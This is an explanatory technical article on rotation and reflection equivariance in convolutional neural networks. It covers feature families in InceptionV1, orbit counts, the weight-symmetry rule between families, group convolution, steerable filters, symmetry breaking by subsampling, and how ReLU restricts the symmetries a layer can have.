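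$$P_r\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\\c\\d\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}d\\a\\b\\c\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{so}\qquad P_r\begin{pmatrix}0.9\\0.3\\0\\0.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.9\\0.3\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row and each column of $P_r$ contains a single 1, and every other entry is 0. A matrix like this, which only reorders a list, is a permutation matrix. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, use this one to represent a quarter turn. If $f(x)$ is the list of responses to image $x$ and $r$ is the quarter turn, then

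$$f(r\cdot x)=P_r\,f(x).$$

This is the earlier definition of equivariance, $f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$, with a permutation as the action on the activations. The permutations must combine in the same way as the rotations, so applying $P_r$ twice is the same as applying the matrix for a half turn, and applying it four times restores the original order.

The equation follows from the idea of rotated copies. Let $t(x)$ be the template's response. A copy turned by $k$ quarter turns responds to an image as the template would if the image were turned back by the same amount, so $f_k(x)=t(r^{-k}\cdot x)$. Rotating the image then gives

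$$f_k(r\cdot x)=t(r^{-k}r\cdot x)=t(r^{-(k-1)}\cdot x)=f_{k-1}(x),$$

which is the shift by one place. The argument also works in reverse. If the equation holds for every image, each neuron responds as the previous one would to the image turned back by 90 degrees, so all four are copies of the first.

The group in this example has only four rotations, so the equation does not constrain a turn of 45 degrees. Such a turn might change the responses to 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which is not a reordering of the original numbers, and the four neurons would still satisfy the definition.

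So far the image has rotated about the centre of the neurons' receptive fields. Activations elsewhere in the image also move. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) describes a network with eight rotated copies of each filter. Rotating the input by 45 degrees rotates each neuron's sheet of activations by 45 degrees and passes it to the next neuron in the cycle. When a photograph rotates, by contrast, its red values move to new positions but stay in the red channel.

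### Equivariance without rotated neurons

A permutation is only one way to satisfy the definition. *Harmonic Networks* (2016) stresses that the transformation of the features need not look like a rotation. *Steerable CNNs* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) requires only that the transformation be linear and the same for every image.

One edge filter can measure the horizontal change in brightness and another the vertical change. If their outputs for some edge are 1 and 0, turning the image by 30 degrees changes them to about 0.87 and 0.5. Multiplying the old outputs by a fixed 2 by 2 matrix gives the new ones for any edge, but neither filter is a copy of the other turned by 30 degrees.

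Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such maps in trained networks. They fitted a matrix to predict how the activations change when images of four simple shapes are flipped or rotated by quarter turns. In a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer, the matrix explained more than 97% of the variation caused by rotating the input. The matrix could mix all the activations freely, and the images were simple, so this doesn't show that the networks contain rotated copies of neurons.

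The only linear maps that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU are those that reorder neurons and rescale them by positive amounts (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*).

### How many copies a template has

Applying every transformation in a group to a template gives its orbit, which is the full set of distinct copies. Some transformations may leave the template unchanged, and these form its stabilizer. The size of the orbit is

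$$\text{orbit size}=\frac{\text{group size}}{\text{stabilizer size}}.$$

The rule holds because two transformations give the same copy exactly when they differ by a member of the stabilizer, so each copy appears once for every member of the stabilizer. The following counts are for ideal templates under 16 rotations, spaced 22.5 degrees apart.

| Template | Rotations that leave it unchanged | Stabilizer size | Distinct features |
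|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0° | 1 | 16 |
| Line | 0°, 180° | 2 | 8 |
| Hatch texture | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 4 | 4 |
| Circle | all 16 | 16 | 1 |

A short family can therefore be complete. Eight line detectors 22.5 degrees apart cover every orientation in this group, because the next eight would repeat them. A single circle detector is also a complete family, and its invariance to rotation is a special case of equivariance. Olah and colleagues found families in InceptionV1 that repeat after 360, 180 and 90 degrees, and gave hatch textures as their example of the 90-degree case.

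The angle after which a feature family repeats depends on the symmetry of the response, not only on how the preferred pattern looks. A Gabor filter with a bright central stripe is unchanged by a half turn, so its family repeats after 180 degrees. One that is bright on one side and dark on the other becomes its own negative after a half turn, so its family repeats after 360 degrees. The Complex Gabor neurons of the next layer respond the same way whichever side is darker, so their family repeats after 180 degrees. Likewise, the family of high-low frequency detectors repeats after 360 degrees, but the family of boundary detectors built from them in 3b repeats after 180.

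The group also has to suit the template. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, but the group of 16 rotations doesn't contain that turn, because 120 is not a multiple of 22.5. The triangle's stabilizer therefore has one member and its orbit has 16, with orientations only 7.5 degrees apart. With 12 rotations, spaced 30 degrees apart, the stabilizer has three members and the orbit has four.

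Adding mirror images to the 16 rotations doubles the group to 32 but adds no members to any family in the table. The mirror image of an arc, for example, is an arc that one of the rotations already produces. Reflections would enlarge a family of S-curves, because no rotation turns an S into its mirror image. Rotations alone give eight distinct copies, since a half turn leaves an S unchanged, and reflections bring the total to 16.

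Designers of equivariant networks use these counts to avoid duplicates. Weiler and Cesa note that giving a cross detector eight channels for eight rotations would store two distinct responses four times each. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they gave some features the full 16 channels and others eight, four or one, because they expected lines and crosses to be common. This network did slightly better than one with the same number of parameters that gave every feature 16 channels. Weiler and Cesa also warn that assuming a symmetry the data lacks could do serious harm.

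### Measuring a template's symmetry

Researchers have to measure the stabilizer in a trained network. Gorton compared how three features in 3b are represented under 16 rotations and their mirror images. The curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after a half turn, as expected from the table.

The images for such a test must be less symmetric than the feature. A straight line looks the same after a half turn, so a curve detector tested only with straight lines would appear to have the same symmetry. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) left the digits 0, 1, 6 and 8 out of a rotation experiment for a similar reason, since an 8 looks much like itself upside down.

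*Structure is in the zoom* (2026) rotates handwritten digits by quarter turns and averages a network's features for each of the four rotations. Differences between these averages account for 0.6% to 9.5% of the variation in the features, depending on the layer and network. Of that part, 97% to 99% repeats after 180 degrees. The paper's explanation is that pen strokes have an orientation but only a weak direction. The result therefore reflects the strokes at least as much as the neurons, and some neurons might respond differently to opposite directions if the strokes had a clearer direction.

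### When hue and orientation overlap

Colour-contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. A group for this family needs transformations that rotate the image and transformations that shift every colour in it by the same angle around the colour wheel.

Take a detector for red on the left and cyan, the opposite hue, on the right. Shifting the hues by 180 degrees gives cyan on the left and red on the right, and so does rotating the original by 180 degrees. If $(h,\theta)$ stands for the detector with hue $h$ on the side facing direction $\theta$, then

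$$(h+180^\circ,\;\theta)=(h,\;\theta+180^\circ).$$

With eight hue shifts, 45 degrees apart, and 16 rotations, the group has $8\times16=128$ members. The identity leaves the template unchanged, and so does a 180-degree hue shift combined with a 180-degree rotation. Each detector in the family can therefore be labeled by two different members of the group, and the orbit contains $128/2=64$ detectors.

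Olah and colleagues draw the family as a chart in which orientation runs through 360 degrees and hue through only 180. Going off the bottom of the chart leads back to the top, with the orientation shifted by 180 degrees. In the example, four steps of 45 degrees in hue lead from red on the left to cyan on the left, which is the original detector rotated by 180 degrees. A 180-degree change in hue is therefore equivalent to a 180-degree change in orientation, so the two are not independent coordinates.

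The same group of 128 gives different counts for other colour features:

- A detector with one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it is unaffected by all 16 rotations, so it has eight versions. Shifting its hue by 180 degrees swaps centre and surround, which no rotation can do.
- A detector for colour of any hue on one side and black and white on the other is unaffected by all eight hue shifts, so it has 16 versions.

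The identity is exact only when a detector's two hues are opposite. If they are 170 degrees apart, the hue shift and the rotation give results that differ by 10 degrees on each side. Real neurons can depart further from the ideal. Olah and colleagues mention some that respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red. These neurons are not shifted copies of ones that respond to a narrow range.

### The catalogue, and the families that fit less well

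Olah and colleagues collected examples of several kinds of family.

| What varies | Examples | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | curves, lines, high-low frequency detectors | mostly early layers |
| Hue | one hue surrounded by its opposite | up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue and orientation | colour contrast | early layers |
| Scale | circles | small ones early, large ones later |
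| Left and right | dog snouts, S-curves, a person beside an animal | middle layers |
| Other properties | snout length, human or dog, camera perspective | various; perspective in a network trained on Places |

A scale family has a smallest and a largest member, unlike a rotation family, which returns to its starting point after a full turn. If an image containing the largest circle a network can detect is doubled in size, the network has no neuron that can detect the enlarged circle. Mathematically, enlarging a circle always changes its size, so its orbit under repeated doubling and halving is infinite. Any scale family in a real network is a finite piece of that orbit.

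The members also tend to be in different layers, because later neurons have larger receptive fields. Enlarging a circle therefore moves activity from one layer to another, while the equation above only reorders neurons within a single layer. Joining the activations of several layers into one list would allow the comparison, but it would not remove the ends. Changing the size is also not fully reversible on a grid of pixels, because shrinking an image discards detail that enlarging it can't restore.

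**Mirror images.** Flipping an image and leaving it unchanged form a group of two. A left-facing and a right-facing snout detector therefore satisfy the definition if each responds to a flipped photograph as the other did to the original. The group that applies changes in the middle layers. A left-facing dog rotated by 180 degrees faces right but is upside down, which is rare in photographs. Weiler and Cesa observe that small features such as edges appear in photographs at every orientation, while larger patterns often appear only upright, though in both mirror forms.

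They build this into some of their networks by switching from rotations and reflections to reflections alone at a certain depth. The 16 curve features form a single orbit, or family, under rotations and reflections, but nine under left-right flips alone. The two that bulge straight up and straight down are each their own mirror image, and the other 14 form seven pairs.

Olah and colleagues also report families with "holes", or missing members. Suppose the downward detector is missing from the example of four. The three remaining neurons give 0.9, 0.3 and 0 for the first photograph, and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 after a quarter turn. No reordering turns the first list into the second, because the 0.3 in first place would have come from the missing neuron. A half turn or a three-quarter turn fails for the same reason. The three neurons are still rotated copies of one template, but the group no longer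 acts on them.

Whether a family is missing a member can depend on whether each member must be a single neuron. Gorton found sparse autoencoder features at orientations between those of the curve neurons, which suggests that a combination of neurons may represent an orientation even when no single neuron is dedicated to it.

InceptionV1 has versions of the same dog-head feature for short and long snouts. The definition requires a transformation that applies to every image, but no simple rule lengthens the snout in an arbitrary photograph of a dog, and some photographs contain no snout. Camera perspective has a related problem, because a photograph doesn't show the surfaces that would come into view if the camera moved.

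Olah and colleagues acknowledge that people wouldn't classically call these cases equivariance, but consider them essentially the same thing. The cases do share the idea of a template with one property that varies. But they lack the test that makes the rotation claim convincing, in which researchers transform a photograph and check whether another neuron responds instead. A researcher could collect photographs of different dog breeds, but the dogs would differ in much more than their snouts.

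### Ten detectors and the ten-element group

Olah and colleagues describe the curve detectors in 3b with the cyclic group of ten elements, $Z_{10}$. In their account, $f$ gives the ten neurons' responses at one position in the image. Each member of the group rotates the image about that position and reorders the neurons to match. They say this satisfies the definition "at least approximately".

The ten rotations in this group are 36 degrees apart, but the plots in *Curve Detectors* show that the neurons are unevenly spaced. This can cause large errors in the responses that the group description predicts. As a made-up example, suppose every neuron's response is a bell curve with a peak of 1 and a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and two neighbours prefer orientations of 0 and 60 degrees. A curve at 0 degrees gives the first neuron a response of 1. If the curve is turned by 36 degrees, the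 group description predicts a response of 1 from the second neuron, but the actual response is only 0.49 because the curve is still 24 degrees from that neuron's preferred orientation.

The group description, $Z_{10}$, also leaves out the weak coverage inside the gap. A curve at 30 degrees, halfway between the two neurons, produces a response of 0.32 in each. If the neurons were evenly spaced, no curve would be more than 18 degrees from the nearest neuron, and that neuron's response would be at least 0.67. Because of the gap, a later layer that relied on the strongest curve response would detect some orientations much less reliably than others.

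The group's basic step has to be a single rotation of the image. Redefining it as "turn to the next neuron" doesn't help, because that turn would be 60 degrees in one place and perhaps 25 in another. The number ten is just how many neurons the researchers counted and has no special connection with curves or photographs.

A more accurate description keeps the template and adds a measured angle $\theta_k$ for each neuron:

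$$f_k(x)\approx t(R_{-\theta_k}\cdot x),$$

where $R_{-\theta_k}$ turns the image back by that angle. This says that the neurons are approximately rotated copies, without requiring the set to be evenly spaced or complete. The group here is the continuous group of all rotations, and the ten neurons are samples from the template's orbit. The description needs ten extra numbers, but it preserves the gaps.

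Even this equation idealizes the neurons, so it helps to set the formal requirements beside the evidence for the curve family.

| The definition requires | The curve experiments show |
|---|---|
| The equation holds for every image | It holds roughly for the rotated photographs and drawn curves tested, with abrupt changes in response to some small changes in the drawings |
| Each rotation in the group has a matching permutation | Neighbouring neurons take over from one another, but at uneven angles |
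| The copies respond identically, apart from rotation | Their tuning curves have similar bell shapes |
| The rotations of the image combine and can be undone | True of ideal images; on a pixel grid, only quarter turns, half turns and flips are exact |

The last row matters for $Z_{10}$ because only two of its ten rotations, those by 0° and 180°, map the pixel grid onto itself. For the other eight, software has to estimate brightness between pixels, so a small mismatch in the responses could come from the rotated image rather than the neurons.

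Olah and colleagues warn that a neuron may have slightly different wiring or a small exception that the description of its family leaves out. A numerical score may not reveal such problems either. To measure equivariance, Bruintjes and colleagues rotate an image and find, for each neuron, the neuron in the same layer whose activations on the original image, once rotated, best match its activations on the rotated image. No one has to pick out a family beforehand. In the early and middle layers of a small network trained on digits, equivariance scores were much higher than invariance scores, which suggests that these layers have more rotated copies than rotation-invariant features. But the method chooses each partner separately, so two neurons can have the same partner, and following the quarter-turn partners twice need not lead to the half-turn partner. A high score is therefore possible even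 when no permutation satisfies the equation.

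## How the weights between feature families rotate

Nothing in InceptionV1's design makes one curve detector a rotated copy of another. If training produced such copies, the weights leading into them must have a matching symmetry. Olah and colleagues found that the patterns of weights between families rotate along with the features. They sorted the circuits (sets of neurons and the weights connecting them) into three types, depending on whether the inputs and outputs have an orientation.

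### Creating orientation and pooling it

In the simplest case, inputs without an orientation feed outputs that have one. High-low frequency detectors, for example, share the same two frequency factors, and the weights from those factors rotate from one detector to the next. InceptionV1 builds detectors for colour beside black and white in the same way, from a general colour factor and a black-and-white factor. Deeper in the network, the same thing happens with mirror images. A neuron for a person beside an animal receives positive weights from human detectors on one side and negative weights on the other. The weights from dog detectors are mostly the reverse, and the neuron's mirror-image partner has the same weights with the two sides swapped.

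In the second type, oriented inputs feed an unoriented output. An example is a neuron that responds to a green spot surrounded by purple. At the spot's left border, purple is on the left and green on the right, so the contrast detector for green on the right must excite the neuron there. At the top border, the detector for green below must excite it, and so on around the spot. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the weight pattern of the first type with inputs and outputs swapped.

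Lines and curves feed unoriented neurons too. Lines at right angles to the radius excite a small-circle detector, and lines along the radius excite a detector for diverging lines. Curve detectors feed circle detectors and "evolutes", the group's name for neurons that respond to curves facing away from the middle. The curve circuits recur at different sizes. Small-curve detectors in conv2d2 feed a small-circle detector in mixed3a, and larger-curve detectors in mixed3b feed a large-circle detector in mixed4a.

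The circuit for dog heads suggests why a network might separate orientations before pooling them. According to Olah and colleagues, InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads over three layers, and each pathway inhibits the other. Both pathways then excite a neuron that responds to heads facing either way. A neuron that ignored the positions of the eyes, fur and snout could respond to both orientations sooner, but it would also respond to a jumble of dog parts.

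### One oriented family feeding another

In the third type, both the input and the output have an orientation, so each weight depends on their relative orientation. Hue is a simple first example, because hues also form a circle. In one circuit between two layers of colour centre-surround detectors, a later neuron receives a positive weight from the earlier neuron with the same hue, negative weights from neurons with slightly different hues, and weights near zero from neurons with very different hues.

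The small curve detectors in 3a feed the larger ones in 3b through 5 by 5 kernels of weights. When the early and late detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve. A small curve that runs along any part of the large curve excites the late detector. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it along the same path. If the two orientations are similar but not equal, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the curve where the small detector fits better.

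The weights from colour-contrast detectors to line detectors depend on the direction of the contrast but not on its hues. A horizontal line detector receives positive weights from contrasts between above and below and negative weights from contrasts between left and right, because a change of colour is evidence for a line when it occurs across the line and evidence against it when it occurs along the line. The circuit therefore belongs to the third type for rotation but to the second type for hue.

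### The rule for the weights

All three types follow from one rule, which Olah and colleagues write as

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}.$$

The weight from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$ stays the same when the transformation $T$ applies to both. To see why, take two families of four neurons, each spaced a quarter turn apart. Let $a_j(p)$ be the activation of earlier neuron $j$ at position $p$, and let $K_{i,j}(u)$ be its weight to later neuron $i$ at offset $u$ in the kernel. Before ReLU, the later neuron's value is

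$$s_i(p)=\sum_j\sum_u K_{i,j}(u)\,a_j(p+u).$$

Now give the image a quarter turn, $r$. If the earlier neurons are rotated copies, each one takes over its predecessor's sheet of activations, turned by 90 degrees, so $a'_j(p)=a_{j-1}(r^{-1}p)$. Putting this into the sum and relabelling the neurons and offsets gives

$$s'_i(p)=\sum_j\sum_u K_{i,j+1}(ru)\,a_j(r^{-1}p+u).$$

For the later neurons to be rotated copies as well, this must equal $s_{i-1}(r^{-1}p)$, which is the same sum with $K_{i-1,j}(u)$ in place of $K_{i,j+1}(ru)$. The two agree for every possible set of activations only if the kernels match. Raising $i$ by one, the condition is

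$$K_{i+1,\,j+1}(ru)=K_{i,j}(u).$$

Moving one neuron along in both families rotates the kernel between them by 90 degrees and changes nothing else. The neurons in the later family must also share the same bias. ReLU preserves the symmetry because it applies the same function to every activation. A network could deviate slightly from this rule and still behave symmetrically on photographs, since photographs don't produce every possible set of activations.

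Sixteen kernels of 25 weights each, or 400 weights, connect four early curve detectors to four late ones. Given the four kernels leading into the late detector for right-bulging arcs, labelled A, B, C and D, the rule determines the other twelve.

| Late detector | From early right | From early up | From early left | From early down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A | B | C | D |
| Up | D, turned 90° | A, turned 90° | B, turned 90° | C, turned 90° |
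| Left | C, turned 180° | D, turned 180° | A, turned 180° | B, turned 180° |
| Down | B, turned 270° | C, turned 270° | D, turned 270° | A, turned 270° |

Only 100 of the 400 weights are independent, because there is one independent kernel for each relative orientation. Kernel A, for matching orientations, is excitatory, and kernel C, for opposite orientations, is inhibitory. If the detectors are also mirror-symmetric, D is B upside down, and the upper and lower halves of A and C mirror each other, which leaves 55 independent weights.

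The same equation covers the simpler circuits. A neuron without an orientation keeps its place when the image turns, so its index doesn't move.

| Circuit, with 5 by 5 kernels | Weights | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| One unoriented neuron to four oriented ones | 100 | 25 |
| Four oriented neurons to one unoriented one | 100 | 25 |
| Four oriented neurons to four oriented ones | 400 | 100 |
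| One unoriented neuron to another | 25 | 7 |

In the last row, the kernel must look the same after a quarter turn. The centre weight can take any value, and the other 24 form six sets of four equal weights.

### How well the examples support the rule

Olah and colleagues claim only that InceptionV1 follows the rule approximately, and they chose examples that are easy to read. They selected the four curve detectors for "clean weights and even spacing" and the hue detectors for their simple circuit. Neurons that respond to a range of hues have more complicated weights. The chosen circuits show that training can produce weights close to the rule, but finding out how often it does so would require measurements over whole layers.

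The four chosen curve detectors also can't be exactly 90 degrees apart if all ten form a ten-element group. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, and 90 is not a multiple of 36.

Neurons with several unrelated functions are another difficulty, which Gorton calls a significant barrier to the original Circuits project. If a neuron with five functions feeds another with five, a single kernel combines 25 possible connections. The rule might then hold between the underlying features but fail between the neurons, and selecting only neurons with one clear function excludes such cases.

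### Why quarter turns are special

A quarter turn moves the weight at $(x,y)$ to $(-y,x)$. Whole-number coordinates stay whole numbers, so every weight lands exactly on a grid position and the rotated kernel contains the same 25 weights in a new order.

A turn of 36 degrees moves the weight at $(2,0)$ to about $(1.62,\,1.18)$, which lies between four grid positions. Software has to interpolate the values at the grid positions, which blurs the kernel. The corner weight at $(2,2)$ moves to $(0.44,\,2.79)$, outside the 5 by 5 grid. Ten such turns add up to a full circle, but they produce a blurred kernel with damaged corners instead of the original. The rule can therefore hold only approximately on a square grid for a family spaced 36 degrees apart, however well the network has learned it.

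### Group convolution

Engineers can also impose the rule from the start. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, generalized convolution for this purpose. Where an ordinary layer only shifts its filter, theirs applies it at every combination of a shift and a quarter turn, so one filter produces four sheets of activations. From the second layer on, the inputs have an orientation as well as a position, and the filter needs a weight for each combination. The output is

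$$[f\star\psi](g)=\sum_{h}\sum_k f_k(h)\,\psi_k(g^{-1}h),$$

where $g$ and $h$ each stand for a position together with an orientation, $f_k(h)$ is the activation of input family $k$ there, and $\psi_k$ holds the weights.

The weight rule is already contained in the expression $g^{-1}h$, which is the position and orientation of the input relative to the output. Transforming both by $t$ leaves it unchanged:

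$$(tg)^{-1}(th)=g^{-1}t^{-1}th=g^{-1}h.$$

When one family of four features feeds another through 5 by 5 kernels, Cohen and Welling's method stores $4\times25=100$ weights. It rotates and reorders these to produce all 400, then passes them to a standard convolution program. The method reduces the number of stored parameters but not the computation, because the network still applies all 400 weights.

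*Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) illustrates a rotation-equivariant network with three types of kernel. The first maps the image to four orientations, the second maps four orientations to four orientations, and the third maps four orientations back to a feature map without orientations. These correspond to the three circuit types in InceptionV1, which the network learned without being designed to.

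Cohen and Welling had partly anticipated that finding. They noted that if an ordinary network learns rotated copies of a filter, the stack of feature maps is equivariant even though no single map is. In their tests on handwritten digits rotated to random angles, an ordinary network had an error rate of 5.03%. A group-convolutional network with about as many parameters had an error rate of 2.28% if it kept the orientations separate until the last convolutional layer, and 3.21% if it pooled them after every layer. Their explanation is that a layer can't detect whether parts are correctly arranged once it has lost their orientations. This would also explain why InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dogs.

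### Steerable filters

Group convolution with quarter turns gives only four orientations, and rotating a filter by other angles blurs it. *The design and use of steerable filters* (Freeman and Adelson, 1991) had already described a solution, which combines a few fixed basis filters to make a filter at any angle.

For the first derivative of a round Gaussian, the horizontal and vertical derivatives $G_0$ and $G_{90}$ are enough. The filter at angle $\theta$ is

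$$G_\theta=\cos\theta\;G_0+\sin\theta\;G_{90}.$$

At 36 degrees the two weights are 0.81 and 0.59. The formula gives the exact value of the rotated filter at every grid point, so no interpolation between pixels is needed. Because convolution is linear, the filters' outputs combine with the same two weights, and two convolutions are enough to compute the response at any angle. Filters with finer angular detail need more basis filters, with a derivative of order $n$ needing $n+1$.

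Weiler, Hamprecht and Storath (2017), in *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs*, made such filters trainable. Their basis filters have the form

$$\psi_{jk}(\rho,\phi)=\tau_j(\rho)\,e^{ik\phi},$$

where $\rho$ is the distance from the centre, $\phi$ is the direction, $\tau_j$ is a ring-shaped profile and $k$ counts the cycles around the ring. Turning one of these by $\theta$ only multiplies it by $e^{-ik\theta}$. The network learns one weight for each basis filter, and multiplying the weights by these factors turns the whole learned filter.

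This lets the designer choose how many orientations to use. Accuracy on the rotated digits improved up to about 12 to 16 orientations. In almost all cases, going from two orientations to four helped more than doubling the number of training images. The symmetry was still imperfect. When Weiler and colleagues tested a network with 16 orientations on digits at other angles, its errors did not repeat exactly every 22.5 degrees. They attribute this to the pixels of the images.

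Steering works on a filter's output before ReLU, because ReLU discards the negative values used in the sums. A layer that passes several orientations through ReLU must therefore compute each one separately, as both Weiler's networks and InceptionV1's curve family do.

### A network with 16 forced copies

To check their interpretation of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues trained a model loosely based on it on ImageNet, designed so that half of its neurons came in 16 rotated copies and the other half were invariant to rotation. In the layer corresponding to InceptionV1's 3b, they found families resembling its curve detectors, boundary detectors, divot detectors (for sharp curves that stick out) and oriented fur detectors (for fur that parts in a particular direction). They regard this as a successful prediction and as some protection against fooling themselves in a field that relies heavily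 on looking at pictures.

The researchers report that many of InceptionV1's large families reappeared among the templates the network learned for its oriented half. This is informative because the network could have learned patterns unlike anything in InceptionV1. The rotated copies are not evidence, because the design guarantees them.

Curves were a fairly safe prediction, however. Olah's group had already found curve detectors in every serious vision model they had examined closely, so one more case adds little evidence. Divots and parted fur are more specific predictions, though the fur detectors may have more to do with the many dogs in ImageNet than with rotation. The researchers also judged the resemblance by eye. The test would have been much stronger if they had listed the expected families before training and counted the misses as well as the hits.

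They also describe the model's accuracy as "abysmal", which they attribute to making no effort to tune it. This barely weakens the claim that the same templates form again, and a feature that appears even in a bad classifier may be robust. The low accuracy is a bigger problem for the idea that one template in 16 orientations can replace a learned family, because later layers might need the small differences between InceptionV1's curve detectors. With only one untuned model, we also can't tell whether the accuracy is low because of poor training or because the constraint is harmful.

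### How subsampling breaks the symmetry

A network with the weight rule built in can still lose its symmetry. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) traces the problem to subsampling, the same striding and pooling that make shift symmetry inexact.

Suppose a row has five pixels, and a layer takes the larger value in each pair, moving two pixels at a time. It uses pixels 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and leaves out pixel 5. After a half turn, the pixel that was first is now last, and the layer leaves that one out instead. The two outputs can contain entirely different numbers. For an input $i$ pixels wide, a window of width $k$ and a step of $s$, the windows fit symmetrically only if

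$$(i-k)\bmod s=0.$$

Here $(5-2)\bmod 2=1$, so the symmetry breaks. Edixhoven and colleagues confirmed the effect with a tiny group-convolutional network whose output should not have changed when its input was rotated by quarter turns. The network learned to distinguish an image from its rotated copy perfectly when the image was 32 pixels wide, but couldn't do so at all when it was 33 pixels wide.

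Larger networks also use this gap without being explicitly trained to. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a group-convolutional ResNet-18 on ImageNet and measured how far its activations were from exact equivariance. In the last stage, this error first fell during training, then rose above its initial level. A similar network also became less equivariant when trained on microscope images of tissue, which have no preferred orientation. The researchers then restored exact equivariance by changing only the input size, and compared accuracy on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The figures for rotated images are averages over all four quarter turns.

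| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet, upright | ImageNet, rotated | CIFAR-10, upright | CIFAR-10, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.0 | 48.1 | 93.2 | 52.7 |
| Group convolution, symmetry broken | 72.5 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 79.2 |
| Group convolution, symmetry exact | 72.6 | 72.6 | 93.4 | 93.4 |

Breaking the symmetry lowered accuracy on rotated images by more than 12 percentage points for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On upright photographs, it made no real difference for ImageNet and raised accuracy by 1.4 points for CIFAR-10, presumably because orientation is a useful cue when nearly every object is upright.

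InceptionV1's first layer does not meet the condition. It moves a 7-pixel filter in steps of two across an image 224 pixels wide, so the filter's centres fall on every second pixel. If the pixels in a row are numbered from 0 to 223, a half turn of the whole image sends pixel $c$ to pixel $223-c$. This swaps odd and even pixels, so the filters land on the pixels they skipped before. Turning the image about one of the filter centres avoids this, because a quarter turn about that point maps the centres onto one another. The curve detectors could therefore still be rotated copies, but turning a photograph about its middle also shifts it by one pixel relative to the filters.

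## How closely trained networks follow rotation symmetry

Olah and colleagues picked their circuits by hand, so their examples don't show how closely a whole network follows the weight rule. Other researchers have measured symmetry across entire layers, mostly in other classifiers. ReLU allows only a few kinds of symmetry inside a network, and knowing them helps in interpreting these measurements.

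### What ReLU allows

Suppose that transforming the image multiplies a layer's values by a matrix $A$ before ReLU and by a matrix $B$ after it. Both matrices must be invertible, because reversing the transformation has to restore the old values. Then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)=B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

for every list of values $x$. As mentioned earlier, the only maps that work are those that reorder neurons and rescale them by positive amounts. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, give a short proof, which also shows that $A$ and $B$ are the same matrix. It tries three kinds of input:

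- Let $x$ be −1 for neuron $k$ and 0 for the rest. ReLU turns this into zeros, so the right side is zero. The left side is zero only if column $k$ of $A$ has no negative entries.
- Let $x$ be 1 for neuron $k$ and 0 for the rest. Since $A$ has no negative entries, ReLU changes nothing, and column $k$ of $A$ equals column $k$ of $B$.
- Suppose one row of $A$ had two positive entries, $p$ for neuron $k$ and $q$ for neuron $m$. Let $x$ be $-q$ for neuron $k$ and $p$ for neuron $m$. On the left, that row gives $-pq+qp=0$. On the right, ReLU first removes the $-q$, and the row gives $qp$, which is positive. The two sides disagree, so each row has only one positive entry.

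The two edge filters described earlier, one for horizontal and one for vertical changes in brightness, fail this test. If their outputs are 0 and −1, both are 0 after ReLU. Rotating the image by 30 degrees changes the outputs to 0.5 and −0.87, which become 0.5 and 0 after ReLU, and no matrix can turn two zeros into those values.

A ReLU layer can therefore respect a symmetry only by swapping neurons or by using neurons that the symmetry leaves unchanged. An image can rotate by any angle, but because neurons can only be reordered in discrete steps, a finite set of oriented neurons can exactly match only a finite set of rotations. Exact symmetry under every rotation would require every neuron to be invariant.

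### Symmetric networks with asymmetric layers

A network can have symmetric outputs without having symmetric layers. Bökman and Kahl's simplest example has two inputs and one hidden neuron, which copies the first input. That neuron's output weight is zero, so the network always outputs zero, even when the inputs are swapped. But the swap makes the hidden neuron copy the other input, whose value can't be obtained by rescaling the first. Neurons with no effect on the output do occur in trained networks, though this one could be deleted without changing the result.

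In another example, the asymmetry is useful. A network with one hidden neuron has to compute the absolute value of a number, which is the same for $x$ and $-x$. If the hidden neuron respects the symmetry, its weight must be zero and the network outputs zero for every input. A neuron that passes on only positive numbers breaks the symmetry but gives the right answer for half the inputs. With two hidden neurons, one for $x$ and one for $-x$, like a pair of opposite Gabor filters, the network is both exact and symmetric.

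A network may also not need detectors for every orientation if each image shows the same feature at several orientations. Bökman and Kahl imagine a dataset in which every picture contains a shape facing left and the same shape facing right. A network that detects only one of the two would classify every picture and its mirror image correctly, but would fail on a picture containing only the other. Similarly, a network could recognize the rim of a clock with several curve detectors missing, because a circle contains arcs at every orientation.

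Bökman and Kahl proved that symmetric outputs imply symmetric layers for two-layer networks whose weight matrices are invertible. Invertible weight matrices require every layer to have the same number of neurons, so the proof doesn't apply to InceptionV1 or most other classifiers.

### Merging a network with its mirror image

One conjecture about larger networks is that a convolutional network trained on images that are as likely to appear mirrored as not will usually end up close to a group-convolutional network. In such a network, every filter is either mirror-symmetric or paired with its mirror image.

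The argument starts with a copy of the network whose initial filters are all flipped left to right. If the copy trains on mirrored versions of the same images in the same order, it remains an exact mirror image of the original throughout training. The copy could also have come from normal training, since mirrored images are just as likely. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that one can usually reorder the neurons of two separately trained networks so that averaging their weights gives a network that still works well. If that holds for the original and its mirrored copy, reordering the original's neurons nearly reproduces the flipped filters. This is the weight rule from the previous section, applied to flips.

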